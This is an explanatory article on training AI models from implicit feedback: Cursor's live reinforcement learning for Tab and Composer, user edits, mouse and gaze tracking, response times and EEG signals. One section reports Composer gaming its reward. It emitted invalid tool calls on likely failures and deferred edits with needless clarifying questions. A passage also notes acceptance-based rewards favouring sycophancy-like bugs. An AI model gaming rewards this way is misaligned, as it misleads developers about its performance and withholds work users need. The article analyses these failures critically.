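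Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this, according to a programmer who examined it in 2022. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid suggestions when the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train the Tab model itself to decide when to show a suggestion.

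Jain illustrates the reward with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The break-even rate is 25%, so a model that maximises this reward makes no suggestion below that rate. A developer could raise the break-even rate to 40% by changing the rewards to 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

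After each round, training changes the probability of every suggestion shown, in proportion to its reward. An acceptance raises a suggestion's probability three times as much as a rejection lowers it, so the two cancel when users accept a quarter of the time. This calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version in training, so each time the model changes, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions. That takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 rounds a day if the process ran continuously, each using data from 25 to 33 million requests.

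The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. That benefits people who dislike interruptions, but programmers were getting hardly any more code they wanted. Jain doesn't give the acceptance rate itself or explain how Cursor compared the two models.

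A model could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only closing brackets. The reward discourages this, because withholding a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance gives up an expected reward of 0.35. Testing on acceptance rate alone would remove that protection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source version of the loop, recommends releasing the new model if its acceptance rate beats the old one's in an A/B test. Such a test can't show that acceptance is a flawed measure, for the same reason that OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on thumbs.

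### Training an agent on live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Given a request in words, Composer reads and edits files and runs commands. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that live training needs no simulated user.

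In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version of its model, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, to check whether the update has made the model worse. The cycle takes about five hours. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

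Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Faster answers may account for some of the drop in complaints.

Larger models are now also trained on data from Cursor's product. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on material that included trillions of tokens of Cursor's data on how people work with code and agents.

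### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarded examples earned nothing, but training probably still encouraged invalid calls because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. When valid attempts at a hard task keep failing, training makes them less likely, and anything it never penalises becomes more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

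The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some clarifying questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, but did not publish the new formula.

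Tab's simpler reward helps show what went wrong. It gives an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance an expected reward of −0.05, while doing nothing earns 0. Doing nothing is the right choice for Tab here, because the programmer keeps typing. But someone who gives an agent clear instructions and gets a question back has lost time, so a reward of 0 for asking is too high.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users object when they don't get what they need. They treat each attempted hack as a bug report. They say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. Both of Composer's tricks left obvious traces, in broken commands and missing edits. Code that looks right, gets accepted and fails a month later leaves no such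 trace, much like the programs that misled Wen and colleagues' raters.

### Why an edit says more than a rejection

Suppose a model suggests a loop that skips the first item in a list. If the programmer rejects it, the rejection counts against the whole loop, as a thumbs down would. If she accepts it and changes the starting index from 1 to 0, she shows where the fault is and how to fix it. Identifying the one wrong token among 50 provides up to log2(50), or about 5.6, bits of information, not counting the replacement. A rejection provides at most 1 bit. She can also make the edit without being able to explain her reasons.

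An edit still doesn't show how widely the change should apply. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this with summaries and emails. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and another copy of GPT-4 simulated a user with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and an informal tone for emails to friends.

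The CIPHER method used GPT-4 to describe the preference that would explain each substantial edit. For a new document, it retrieved the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents and added them to the prompt. The model's weights stayed the same, and a user could read and correct the descriptions. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 documents, which is the fewest tokens the user would have to insert, delete or replace.

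| What the model used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from past edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits as examples (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Using raw edits hardly reduced editing for emails, and applying one preference to every summary led to more editing than learning no preferences at all. Someone who deletes an emoji from a report to their manager may still want emojis in messages to friends.

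Three human participants left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77% of those written using the true preference. However, they were editing to suit a preference the researchers had given them, not their own.

More recent work uses edits to retrain the model. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one edit supplies three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate, the edited and original texts form a pair for DPO, and the edit distance is a penalty that reinforcement learning could reduce. They tested the first two on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with another language model simulating the user. The simulated users were either "thorough", correcting everything they disliked, or "partial", correcting only part of it.

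| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The numbers are the trained model's edit distances per answer token with a user who edits thoroughly, so lower is better. Misra and colleagues' theory predicts that imitation works best with thorough edits, because a half-corrected text still contains faults for the model to copy. Training on pairs assumes only that the edited text is better than the original. The summary results fit this, since imitating partial edits achieved almost nothing. Combining the two methods worked far better than either alone on summaries, but didn't help on emails with partial edits. The researchers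 can't fully explain this, but they suspect the two methods were badly balanced.

Simulated users edit only to satisfy their assigned preferences. A programmer may also change accepted code because the plan changed or a variable needs a new name, and in the data those changes look like corrections.

Tab's basic reward counts an accepted suggestion as a success even if the programmer fixes it a second later. It also ignores what they type after a rejection, although that shows what they wanted instead.

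### What acceptance leaves out

Programmers sometimes accept code and later remove it. When Cursor tests changes to its harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, it measures a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes still in the codebase after fixed intervals. If a programmer accepts 100 lines and deletes 40 the next day, the acceptance rate is 100%, but the Keep Rate after two days is 60%. Bad code can also remain because nobody has looked at it, so a high Keep Rate doesn't prove that the code is good.

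Waiting longer would catch more faults, but it conflicts with the need for fresh data. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. At one version every five hours, a fault that surfaces after three weeks would have come from a model about 100 versions old.

A hypothetical example shows how much this delay could matter. Users accept a quick solution 60% of the time and a more careful one 50% of the time, but 5% of the accepted quick solutions later fail, compared with 1% of the careful ones. Under Tab's simple rule, the quick solution scores an average of 0.35 and the careful one 0.25, so training favours the quick one. If the rule also subtracted more than 4 points for each later failure, roughly the reward for five or six accepted suggestions, the careful solution would score higher. A security flaw could easily cost a company far more than that, but the reward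 doesn't include that loss.

Some users accept code without reading it. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* reports, using Cursor's data, that the share of developers letting agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. The rise coincided with the release of two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Some of these developers may still review the code later, but Cursor can no longer tell from the commit alone whether anyone approved of the code.

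Suppose 60% of users are attentive, accepting 90% of good edits and 30% of poor ones, while the other 40% accept everything. Overall, users then accept 94% of good edits and 58% of poor ones, so the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36. If training encourages edits with an acceptance rate above 50% and discourages those below it, training on attentive users alone would discourage poor edits, but training on all users would encourage them.

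Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. Cursor, summarising a study of its users, reports that junior developers are more likely to accept code from Tab and senior developers more likely to accept code from agents. The rate of agent acceptances rises by about 6% for each additional standard deviation of experience. Senior developers may give agents better instructions, or they may have a different threshold for applying generated code. A shift in the mix of users could therefore change the acceptance rate even if the model stayed the same.

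Even an attentive user can reward a mistake. Tab is rewarded for predicting what the programmer will accept, and a programmer about to write a bug may well accept a suggestion that contains it. This resembles sycophancy, although it involves no flattery.

### Tasks without a visible next action

These weaknesses are easier to manage in code than in most other uses of a language model. The programmer responds to a suggestion in the editor where it appears, usually within seconds, and needs the result to work. The editor has the exact text of the suggestion and of whatever replaced it. Developers can also run programs against tests, which don't depend on anyone's approval.

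An email draft shares some of these advantages, because the user may edit it before sending. Advice has almost none of them. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, the relevant action happens weeks later, outside the chat. The user could end the conversation because the advice was helpful or because it was useless. Even if the developer learned that the person had resigned, that wouldn't show the advice was good. Similarly, a user who copies an explanation of a tax rule shows that they wanted the text, but not that it was correct.

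Coding is losing some of its advantage as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours or less often, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, because people would be judging a finished result. A single judgement would have to cover a lot of work, which is why Cursor added written feedback to the training of Composer 2.5.

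## Mouse movements, eye movements and response times

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer, unlike a programmer shown a suggested line of code, can close the window without reacting to it. They will still have scrolled, moved the mouse, looked at some parts longer than others and taken some time to make up their mind. Search engines have long learned from clicks, but Chang and colleagues point out that people rarely click on anything in a chatbot's answer. They therefore tested whether mouse and eye movements could be used instead.

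### Recording people as they read

The study's dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 exchanges between chatbots and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers picked topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well, and asked at least three questions about each. In 695 exchanges, two models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. In the other 641, one model answered, and the worker scored the answer from 1 to 5 and compared it with the previous one.

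About every 0.1 seconds, the website recorded the position of the mouse and an estimate, from an ordinary webcam, of where the worker was looking. Workers first clicked on buttons around the screen while looking at them, so that the software could match images of their eyes to known positions. The team later removed 24 of the 83 workers for looking at too little of the answers and summarising them poorly, leaving 59. Just 27 people had done 80% of the tasks.

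The researchers turned each recording into numbers, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the worker reached in it. They fed these numbers and the lengths of the question and answers into a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, and the forest outputs the most common prediction. The researchers trained the forest on four fifths of the side-by-side comparisons, used it to predict the workers' choices in the remaining fifth, and rotated the fifths until they had a prediction for every comparison.

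### From 55% to 64%

The forest predicted 64.2% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. ModernBERT, a language model trained on the same comparisons but given only the text, predicted 55.5% correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't trained on them, predicted 53.0%. The text was a weak predictor because capable models wrote all the answers, and workers who didn't know the topic seldom found an obvious error in either of the two they compared.

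Part of the nine-point gain probably comes from how the team chose its features. It trained a forest on all 695 comparisons and kept the 50 features that this forest relied on most before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test comparisons had helped to pick the features. A forest that used every feature avoided this problem and was right 60.7% of the time. That is about 36 more correct predictions out of 695 than ModernBERT made, a difference near the edge of what chance could produce. The team doesn't report a forest trained on text lengths alone, which would show how much the behaviour added.

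Even a weak prediction could be useful, because the user doesn't have to do anything extra. If the forest's errors are random, a prediction that is right 60.7% of the time gives about 0.033 bits of information about the choice, or about 330 bits over 10,000 comparisons. If 1% of users stated their choice instead, the same comparisons would yield at most 100 bits.

Behaviour may also predict preferences that don't last. People move the mouse in the same minute as they choose, so the movements can reflect a choice they would reverse three days later. Chang and colleagues didn't repeat any comparisons, so their study can't show how many of the correctly predicted choices were stable.

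### Why long answers need the mouse

Each answer had its own text box, and a worker could scroll through a long answer only with the mouse over its box. The position of the mouse therefore showed which long answer the worker was reading and roughly how far they had got. Short answers fitted in their boxes, so the mouse could be anywhere while the worker read. Consistent with this, mouse and gaze were strongly correlated for medium and long answers but only weakly for short ones, where the forest relied much more on gaze.

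*A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results* (Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva, 2025) describes mouse movement as a fair stand-in for gaze on pages of search results too. Scrolling probably explains this, since those pages are also usually longer than the screen.

People tended to prefer the answer they had read further into, though the effect levelled off towards both ends. They also read the left answer faster than the right one, regardless of which was better, so reading time partly reflects the layout. Someone may also linger on an answer because it is confusing. The forest model can allow for some of this by combining features, but rewarding reading time alone would encourage answers that take longer to read.

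### Could the recording give the choice away?

The website kept recording while workers rated the answers. Clicks on the rating buttons were not themselves features, because the rating questions were below the text and the forest used only positions inside the answers' text boxes. But some features covered the whole recording, including the time spent on ratings. For others, the team removed the rating periods, though it had to estimate when they occurred.

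Chang and colleagues divided each recording into 20 equal slices and measured how far into the answer the worker was in each. Feature selection removed most of these measurements but kept those from the beginning and end. The last slices may overlap with the rating. A worker who has already settled on the left answer may glance back at it while scoring it, and the forest would then detect a decision instead of predicting one. A harmless explanation is that the last slices show whether the worker finished reading. Cutting every recording at the first click on a rating and retraining the forest could help tell these explanations apart, but they report no such test.

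They also don't mention keeping each worker's data in a single set when they split it for training and testing. With so few people doing most of the tasks, a random split would put data from nearly all of them in both sets. It would also spread questions from the same conversation, all answered by the same two models, across both sets. A forest's score could then depend partly on patterns specific to each worker, although adding inputs that identified the five most active workers or the models didn't improve its predictions. The accuracy for a completely new user is still unknown, and the workers' reading styles differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some went back over what they had read, and some barely read at all.

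### A paid task and ordinary use

The study's instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse where they were looking. People at home get no such instruction, so the link between mouse and gaze may be weaker there. The correlation was weak for short answers, so many workers may have ignored the instruction, but the study can't separate the instruction's effect from that of scrolling.

Other conditions differed from ordinary use. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, knew they would have to rate the answers, and sat in front of a running webcam. Most chatbots show one answer at a time on a page that scrolls as a whole, and phone users don't have a mouse.

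In exchanges with a single answer, the forest predicted whether the worker preferred the current answer to the previous one. It was right 62.9% of the time, against 52.4% for ModernBERT. This test used only 248 comparisons, because workers preferred the current answer 70% of the time and the team discarded many of those cases to balance the data. When the forest had to predict the score of a single answer, as a company would need to do to replace missing star ratings, it explained only about 5% of the variation. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to workers who used the scale differently and rarely changed their scores within a session.

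### A gain of 0.35 points out of 10

Chang and colleagues next used the predictions as training labels for eight small models with one to four billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate all the collected answers, then trained on the predicted preferences with a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. Before and after this second step, GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows the average gain, which has a standard error of about 0.05 in every row.

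| Source of the preferences | Choices predicted correctly | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (ModernBERT) | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Forest without mouse data | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Forest without gaze data | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Forest with both | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The 64% accuracy and the near tripling of the gain came from different forests, although the study's abstract attributes both to a single reward model. The most accurate forest used both mouse and gaze data, but its gain was only 0.19, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.12 for text. The forest without gaze data gained 0.35, nearly three times the figure for text.

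That 0.35 is probably not pure chance, since all eight models improved. With labels from text alone, five improved, one stayed the same and two got worse. But the accuracy of the predictions can't explain the pattern, because removing the gaze data made them slightly worse and the trained models better. Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest with both kinds of data fitted noise in the webcam estimates, which hurt longer answers most.

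Oddly, the predicted choices also trained a model better than the real ones. The researchers attribute this to having to use ordinary DPO for the workers' choices, which came without a level of confidence. The comparison therefore changes the training method as well as the source of the labels. Asking workers to mark each choice as "slightly better" or "much better" would have made it fairer.

The gain with mouse data rose from 0.22 for short answers to 0.43 for long ones, and the team concludes from this that mouse data help more with longer answers. But the gain with text labels also rose, from 0.07 to 0.27, so the advantage of mouse data over text was about 0.15 for both short and long answers. It was largest, at 0.36, for medium ones. Length here refers to the trained models' answers, not the answers the workers had read.

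A small human check supports the general direction. People compared one model's answers to 30 questions before and after training. When the training labels came from the full forest, they preferred the trained answer 50% of the time and the original 37%. When the labels came from text alone, they preferred the original 47% of the time and the trained answer 29%. The check didn't include the forest that produced the 0.35.

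None of the forests can replace an ordinary reward model, because they all need a recording of someone reading the answer. Like Cursor's training, they depend on live users.

### Gaze data without readers

Researchers can also predict eye movements instead of recording them. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) did this in *Seeing Eye to AI*. Their method, GazeReward, gives a reward model both the words of a text and estimates of how long people would look at each one. The estimates come from existing models that learned from eye-tracking recordings of people reading other English texts.

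The researchers tested it on two public human preference datasets, with 416 and 364 test pairs. The table shows accuracy without gaze features and with the best version of those features, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward model built on | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% |

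Picking the best version of the method by its test score overstates its benefit, but all 30 combinations of model, dataset and features beat the version without gaze. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also report gains of over 40% on RewardBench for the Mistral model. This is a relative increase, from 41.2%, which is worse than guessing, to 60.5%.

GazeReward calculates reading times from an answer's text instead of measuring them, so these gains can't come from knowing how anyone reacted to the answer. The reward model already had that text, so in principle it could have derived the same information without these estimates. The estimates may still make learning easier, because each reward model trained on only about 6,000 pairs and they add information from other readers about which words slow people down. This benefit might disappear with far more training pairs.

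Gaze may not be the reason for the improvement. The researchers added a small trainable network to feed in the estimated reading times, but the reward model they compared against had neither the network nor the estimates, so the network alone might explain the gain. Reading time also depends heavily on word length and rarity, so a list of word frequencies might have helped as much. Shuffling the estimated times among the words would be a simple test. If accuracy stayed the same, the times themselves did not contribute to the improvement.

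Lopez-Cardona's team used eye trackers in a laboratory to record people reading chatbot answers. Chang and colleagues mention the resulting dataset, OASST-ETC. Such recordings are cleaner than webcam estimates, but a company can't put an eye tracker in front of every user.

### Quick choices and strong preferences

A rater's response time is much easier to record than gaze. It might also indicate how strong a preference is, which a choice between two answers doesn't show. People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close. Market researchers have used this idea since at least 1979, when Tyzoon Tyebjee proposed measuring preferences for brands by response time.

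Psychologists describe the link between response time and strength of preference with the drift-diffusion model. A rater comparing answers A and B gathers small, noisy pieces of evidence, and a running total moves up when the evidence favours A and down when it favours B. The rater picks A if the total reaches an upper limit and B if it reaches a lower one. If A is much better, the total climbs quickly and almost always reaches the upper limit. If the answers are equally good, the total takes longer to reach a limit, and chance determines which one it reaches.

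Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas. With the limits at +1 and −1, and r for the difference in value between A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average decision time = tanh(r) / r

The first formula is Bradley-Terry with a score gap of 2r. In the second, tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as r grows, so large differences in value lead to short response times. The table uses these formulas and assumes that a choice between equally good answers takes 10 seconds on average.

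| Score gap | Raters who choose A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 2 | 88% | 7.6 seconds |
| 4 | 98.2% | 4.8 seconds |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.5 seconds |

For close pairs, choices are more informative than response times. When the gap grows from 0 to 1, A's share rises by 23 percentage points while the average time hardly changes. Response times are more informative when a pair is lopsided, because nearly everyone chooses A whether the gap is 4 or 8. A developer would need hundreds of raters to tell those two gaps apart by choices, but the average time differs between them by a factor of two.

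Sawarni and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple reward models, in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. As the differences in value grow, the error of a model trained only on choices grows exponentially, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows far more slowly. In a test on a public collection of about 500,000 images made by AI models, their method estimated the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. But the researchers simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, which the method also assumes, so the test can't show whether real people behave that way.

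Response times might also help when raters disagree. Suppose again that 73 raters mildly like an answer and 27 find it harmful. If the 27 decide in three seconds and the 73 take nine, the minority may feel more strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this idea to estimate the average strength of preference among raters, even when the developer has only one choice and one response time from each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a reward model can't always learn what a new kind of rater values from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. Both papers rely on the drift-diffusion model, and the second also assumes that several annotators share exactly the same values.

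### Response times from real raters

When people choose between chatbot answers, they spend most of the time before the choice reading. Two answers totaling 600 words take two minutes to read at 300 words a minute and three minutes at 200. This 60-second difference is eight times the range of decision times in the table. Sawarni and colleagues allow for a period before the decision begins, but they treat its length as known. That is reasonable for images, which people take in at a glance, but they acknowledge that with language the length of this period may depend on the text.

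Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to get round this by comparing times only within similar groups, such as choices made by the same annotator. Within a group, their method uses only the order of the times. If an annotator took 20 seconds over one pair and 50 over another, the reward model learns to put a wider gap between the scores of the answers in the first pair. In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data. The method did clearly worse when the times were shuffled, so the times were contributing.

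The benefit disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared models' answers. The team grouped the times by annotator and by text length, but the resulting reward model performed poorly. They conclude that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in this dataset, and suggest that this was because the recorded time also covered other questions, including a written justification. A dataset with a single click per pair might give a better result.

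The same method did work with a different signal. MultiPref has four judgements of each pair, and ranking pairs by how far the annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Asking annotators whether their preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Information about the strength of a preference can therefore improve a reward model, but the signal that worked best requires several people to judge every pair, while response time would have required no extra work from annotators.

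Even a perfectly measured decision time may not show how much a difference matters. Raters can reject an answer for a trivial typo almost at once, while a careful rater may need ten minutes to find a fatal error that justifies rejecting one of two long proofs. A reward model that treats faster decisions as stronger preferences would penalise the typo more than the fatal error. Speed is a better guide to the strength of a preference when people judge by liking, as with snacks or pictures, than when they have to check something.

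### Consent and privacy

People may not know that a website is tracking their mouse, whereas they know they are giving a judgement when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also can't easily choose which mouse movements to share, and these can expose private matters. For example, a record of which paragraph someone reread in an answer about a medical symptom may reveal more about their worries than their question did.

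Chang and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and a consent page told workers about the webcam before they began. They didn't store video, and they replaced the workers' IDs before releasing the data. Even so, they warn that their results may encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without users' consent. Mouse tracking is the greater risk, because browsers ask for permission before turning on a camera but let any web page follow the mouse over that page without asking. Removing names may not be enough to protect people's identities, since the way a person moves a mouse can be distinctive.

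A company could reduce the intrusion by calculating a few totals on the user's own device, such as the seconds spent on each answer, and discarding the rest of the data. It could also ask users for permission first, but then it would learn only from those who agree, which is the same self-selection problem that affects thumbs ratings.

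## Brain signals as feedback

Mouse and eye movements can show which part of an answer someone is reading, but they are only weak evidence of whether the person likes it. Some researchers hope to measure that judgement more directly with a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals from the brain to a computer. People use some of these devices deliberately, for instance to move a cursor by thought. A passive brain-computer interface requires no effort from the user and estimates their mental state while they do something else.

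Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, introduced the idea of passive interfaces. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he calls his current work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act as people want. He has a commercial interest in the claim as a co-founder of Zander Labs, which works on passive interfaces. According to The Existential Hope Podcast, Germany's cybersecurity agency has invested €30 million in research on passive interfaces.

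Readers rate few answers, but a decoder (a program that interprets brain recordings) could guess their opinion of every answer. As with mouse movements, many weak guesses can provide more information than thumbs on 1% of answers. A continuous recording might also show which sentence caused a reaction. Readers can't invent that reaction afterwards, as people often do with written reasons.

That advantage disappears with paid raters. After reading an answer, they can press a button in about a second and provide up to 1 bit, over 30 times as much as a guess that is right 60% of the time. Brain signals would therefore add most where people don't press buttons, but few of those people are likely to wear electrodes.

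### From voltages to labels

Most of this research uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp measure the tiny voltage changes that large groups of brain cells produce when they are active together. EEG can follow changes over thousandths of a second, but the skull blurs the signals, so it can't pick out individual cells. Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* stresses that EEG is very different from reading someone's thoughts or inner monologue.

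Researchers often look for the error-related potential, a change in the EEG that occurs when a person notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this signal is appealing because it is automatic and involuntary, so researchers can collect it without interrupting the task.

*Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) shows how a brain recording becomes a label. Twelve adults observed movements and pressed a button when they thought one was incorrect.

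1. A cap with 64 electrodes recorded their EEG.
2. Software separated the recording into components and removed those that came from eye movements and muscles.
3. The researchers cut the recording into short segments. When a participant reported an error, they lined up the segment with the button press.
4. They adjusted the segments for differences in overall signal strength between trials and between people.
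5. A classifier learned which patterns went with reported errors, so that it could label new segments.

A developer could use the classifier's output as a thumbs-down. But the classifier learned from button presses, which are explicit feedback. Preparing to press a button also changes the EEG, so researchers have to check that such a decoder detects the error and not the hand movement.

When errors are rare, most of a decoder's flags can also be false alarms. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80% of the sentences in which a reader notices an error, and 80% of the rest. If the reader notices an error in 50 of 1,000 sentences, the decoder flags 40 of those but also 190 of the other 950, so only 17% of its flags are right. Combining signals from many readers would help, as long as the decoder doesn't make the same mistakes on all of them.

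### Twelve people reading film reviews

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) describe what they believe is the first attempt to align a language model with EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The readers saw one sentence at a time and tried to work out whether it was positive, negative or neutral.

Harada and Oseki paired the sentences and treated a positive one as better than a neutral or negative one. They then trained a decoder, built on the language model Llama 3 8B, to score the better sentence higher, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model. The decoder received the text and, for each word, 840 numbers describing the reader's EEG while they looked at that word. The table shows how often the decoder ranked new pairs correctly.

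| Decoder's input | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

EEG added 3.6 percentage points for one model and 2.5 for the other, so most of the performance came from the text. Harada and Oseki point out that random noise made the decoder worse, which suggests that the EEG contained relevant information. But noise is a weak control, and a stricter one would give the decoder real EEG from the wrong sentence. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses shuffled recordings of this kind to test whether a benefit depends on matching each recording to the right event. Harada and Oseki also used gaze to decide which stretch of EEG belonged to which word, so part of their gain may reflect how people looked at the text.

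The decoder's labels came from an existing collection of film reviews, so it didn't learn what the 12 readers liked. A reader who enjoyed a scathing review would still count as preferring a kind one.

In the last step, Harada and Oseki used DPO to train GPT-2 Large, a very old and small model, to write more positive film reviews. They labelled the same 506 pairs of sentences in three ways, using the EEG decoder, people's ratings on a five-level scale, and the text-only decoder. GPT-4o then judged which trained model's reviews were more positive. The model trained on EEG labels did about as well as the other two, or slightly better.

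Labels from text alone worked about as well, so this doesn't show that EEG helped. The task also rewarded only a positive tone, which a model can learn from fairly rough labels. When the researchers gave the trained model the opening "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", it continued the question, answered "Absolutely!" and then praised the players of a "great team". The continuation was more positive than the original review, but hardly better written.

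### Comparing answers about images

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) comes closer to how developers collect preferences. Researchers recorded EEG from 21 participants as they compared pairs of answers from models that respond to images as well as text. The recordings contained some information about preferences and reflected human labels more than AI-generated ones.

Adding EEG to existing reward models did not improve them, though real EEG consistently beat random noise. These results are compatible because extra inputs give a model more chances to learn accidental patterns, and the useful information in the EEG may have been too weak to make up for that. A larger dataset could change the result. The abstract reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

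The participants were also comparing answers on purpose. Their EEG may have reflected the effort of choosing between answers, which someone just reading a chatbot's answer doesn't have to do. A decoder that works during a rating task might therefore fail in ordinary use, where developers need it most.

### The wrong goal or the wrong method

Like a thumb down, a simple error signal doesn't identify the fault. KAIST, a South Korean university, announced in September 2026 that it and Microsoft Research Asia had developed a way to distinguish two kinds of mistake. The underlying paper, *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*, appeared online in IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics in August.

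The team recorded EEG while people watched an AI system perform tasks, and looked for two responses. A reward prediction error occurs when the system has misunderstood the person's goal. A state prediction error occurs when the goal is right but the method isn't what the person expected. If a thirsty person expects a robot to pass a bottle of water, tidying the bottle away would cause a reward prediction error, while filling a glass would cause a state prediction error.

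Knowing which kind of mistake occurred could save the robot a lot of guessing. If it is considering four goals and three methods for each, it has 12 combinations to choose from. A simple error signal rules out only the combination it tried, leaving 11. A signal that only the method was wrong leaves two, and a signal that the goal was wrong leaves nine.

According to KAIST, each of the two mistakes produced its own EEG pattern, both together produced a third, and a deep-learning decoder could tell them apart. The team then simulated how an AI system could use these signals. When a person's goal suddenly changed, a system that used both signals adapted faster than systems that used only one of them or only the person's behaviour. It also adapted faster than existing methods when some of the signals were missing.

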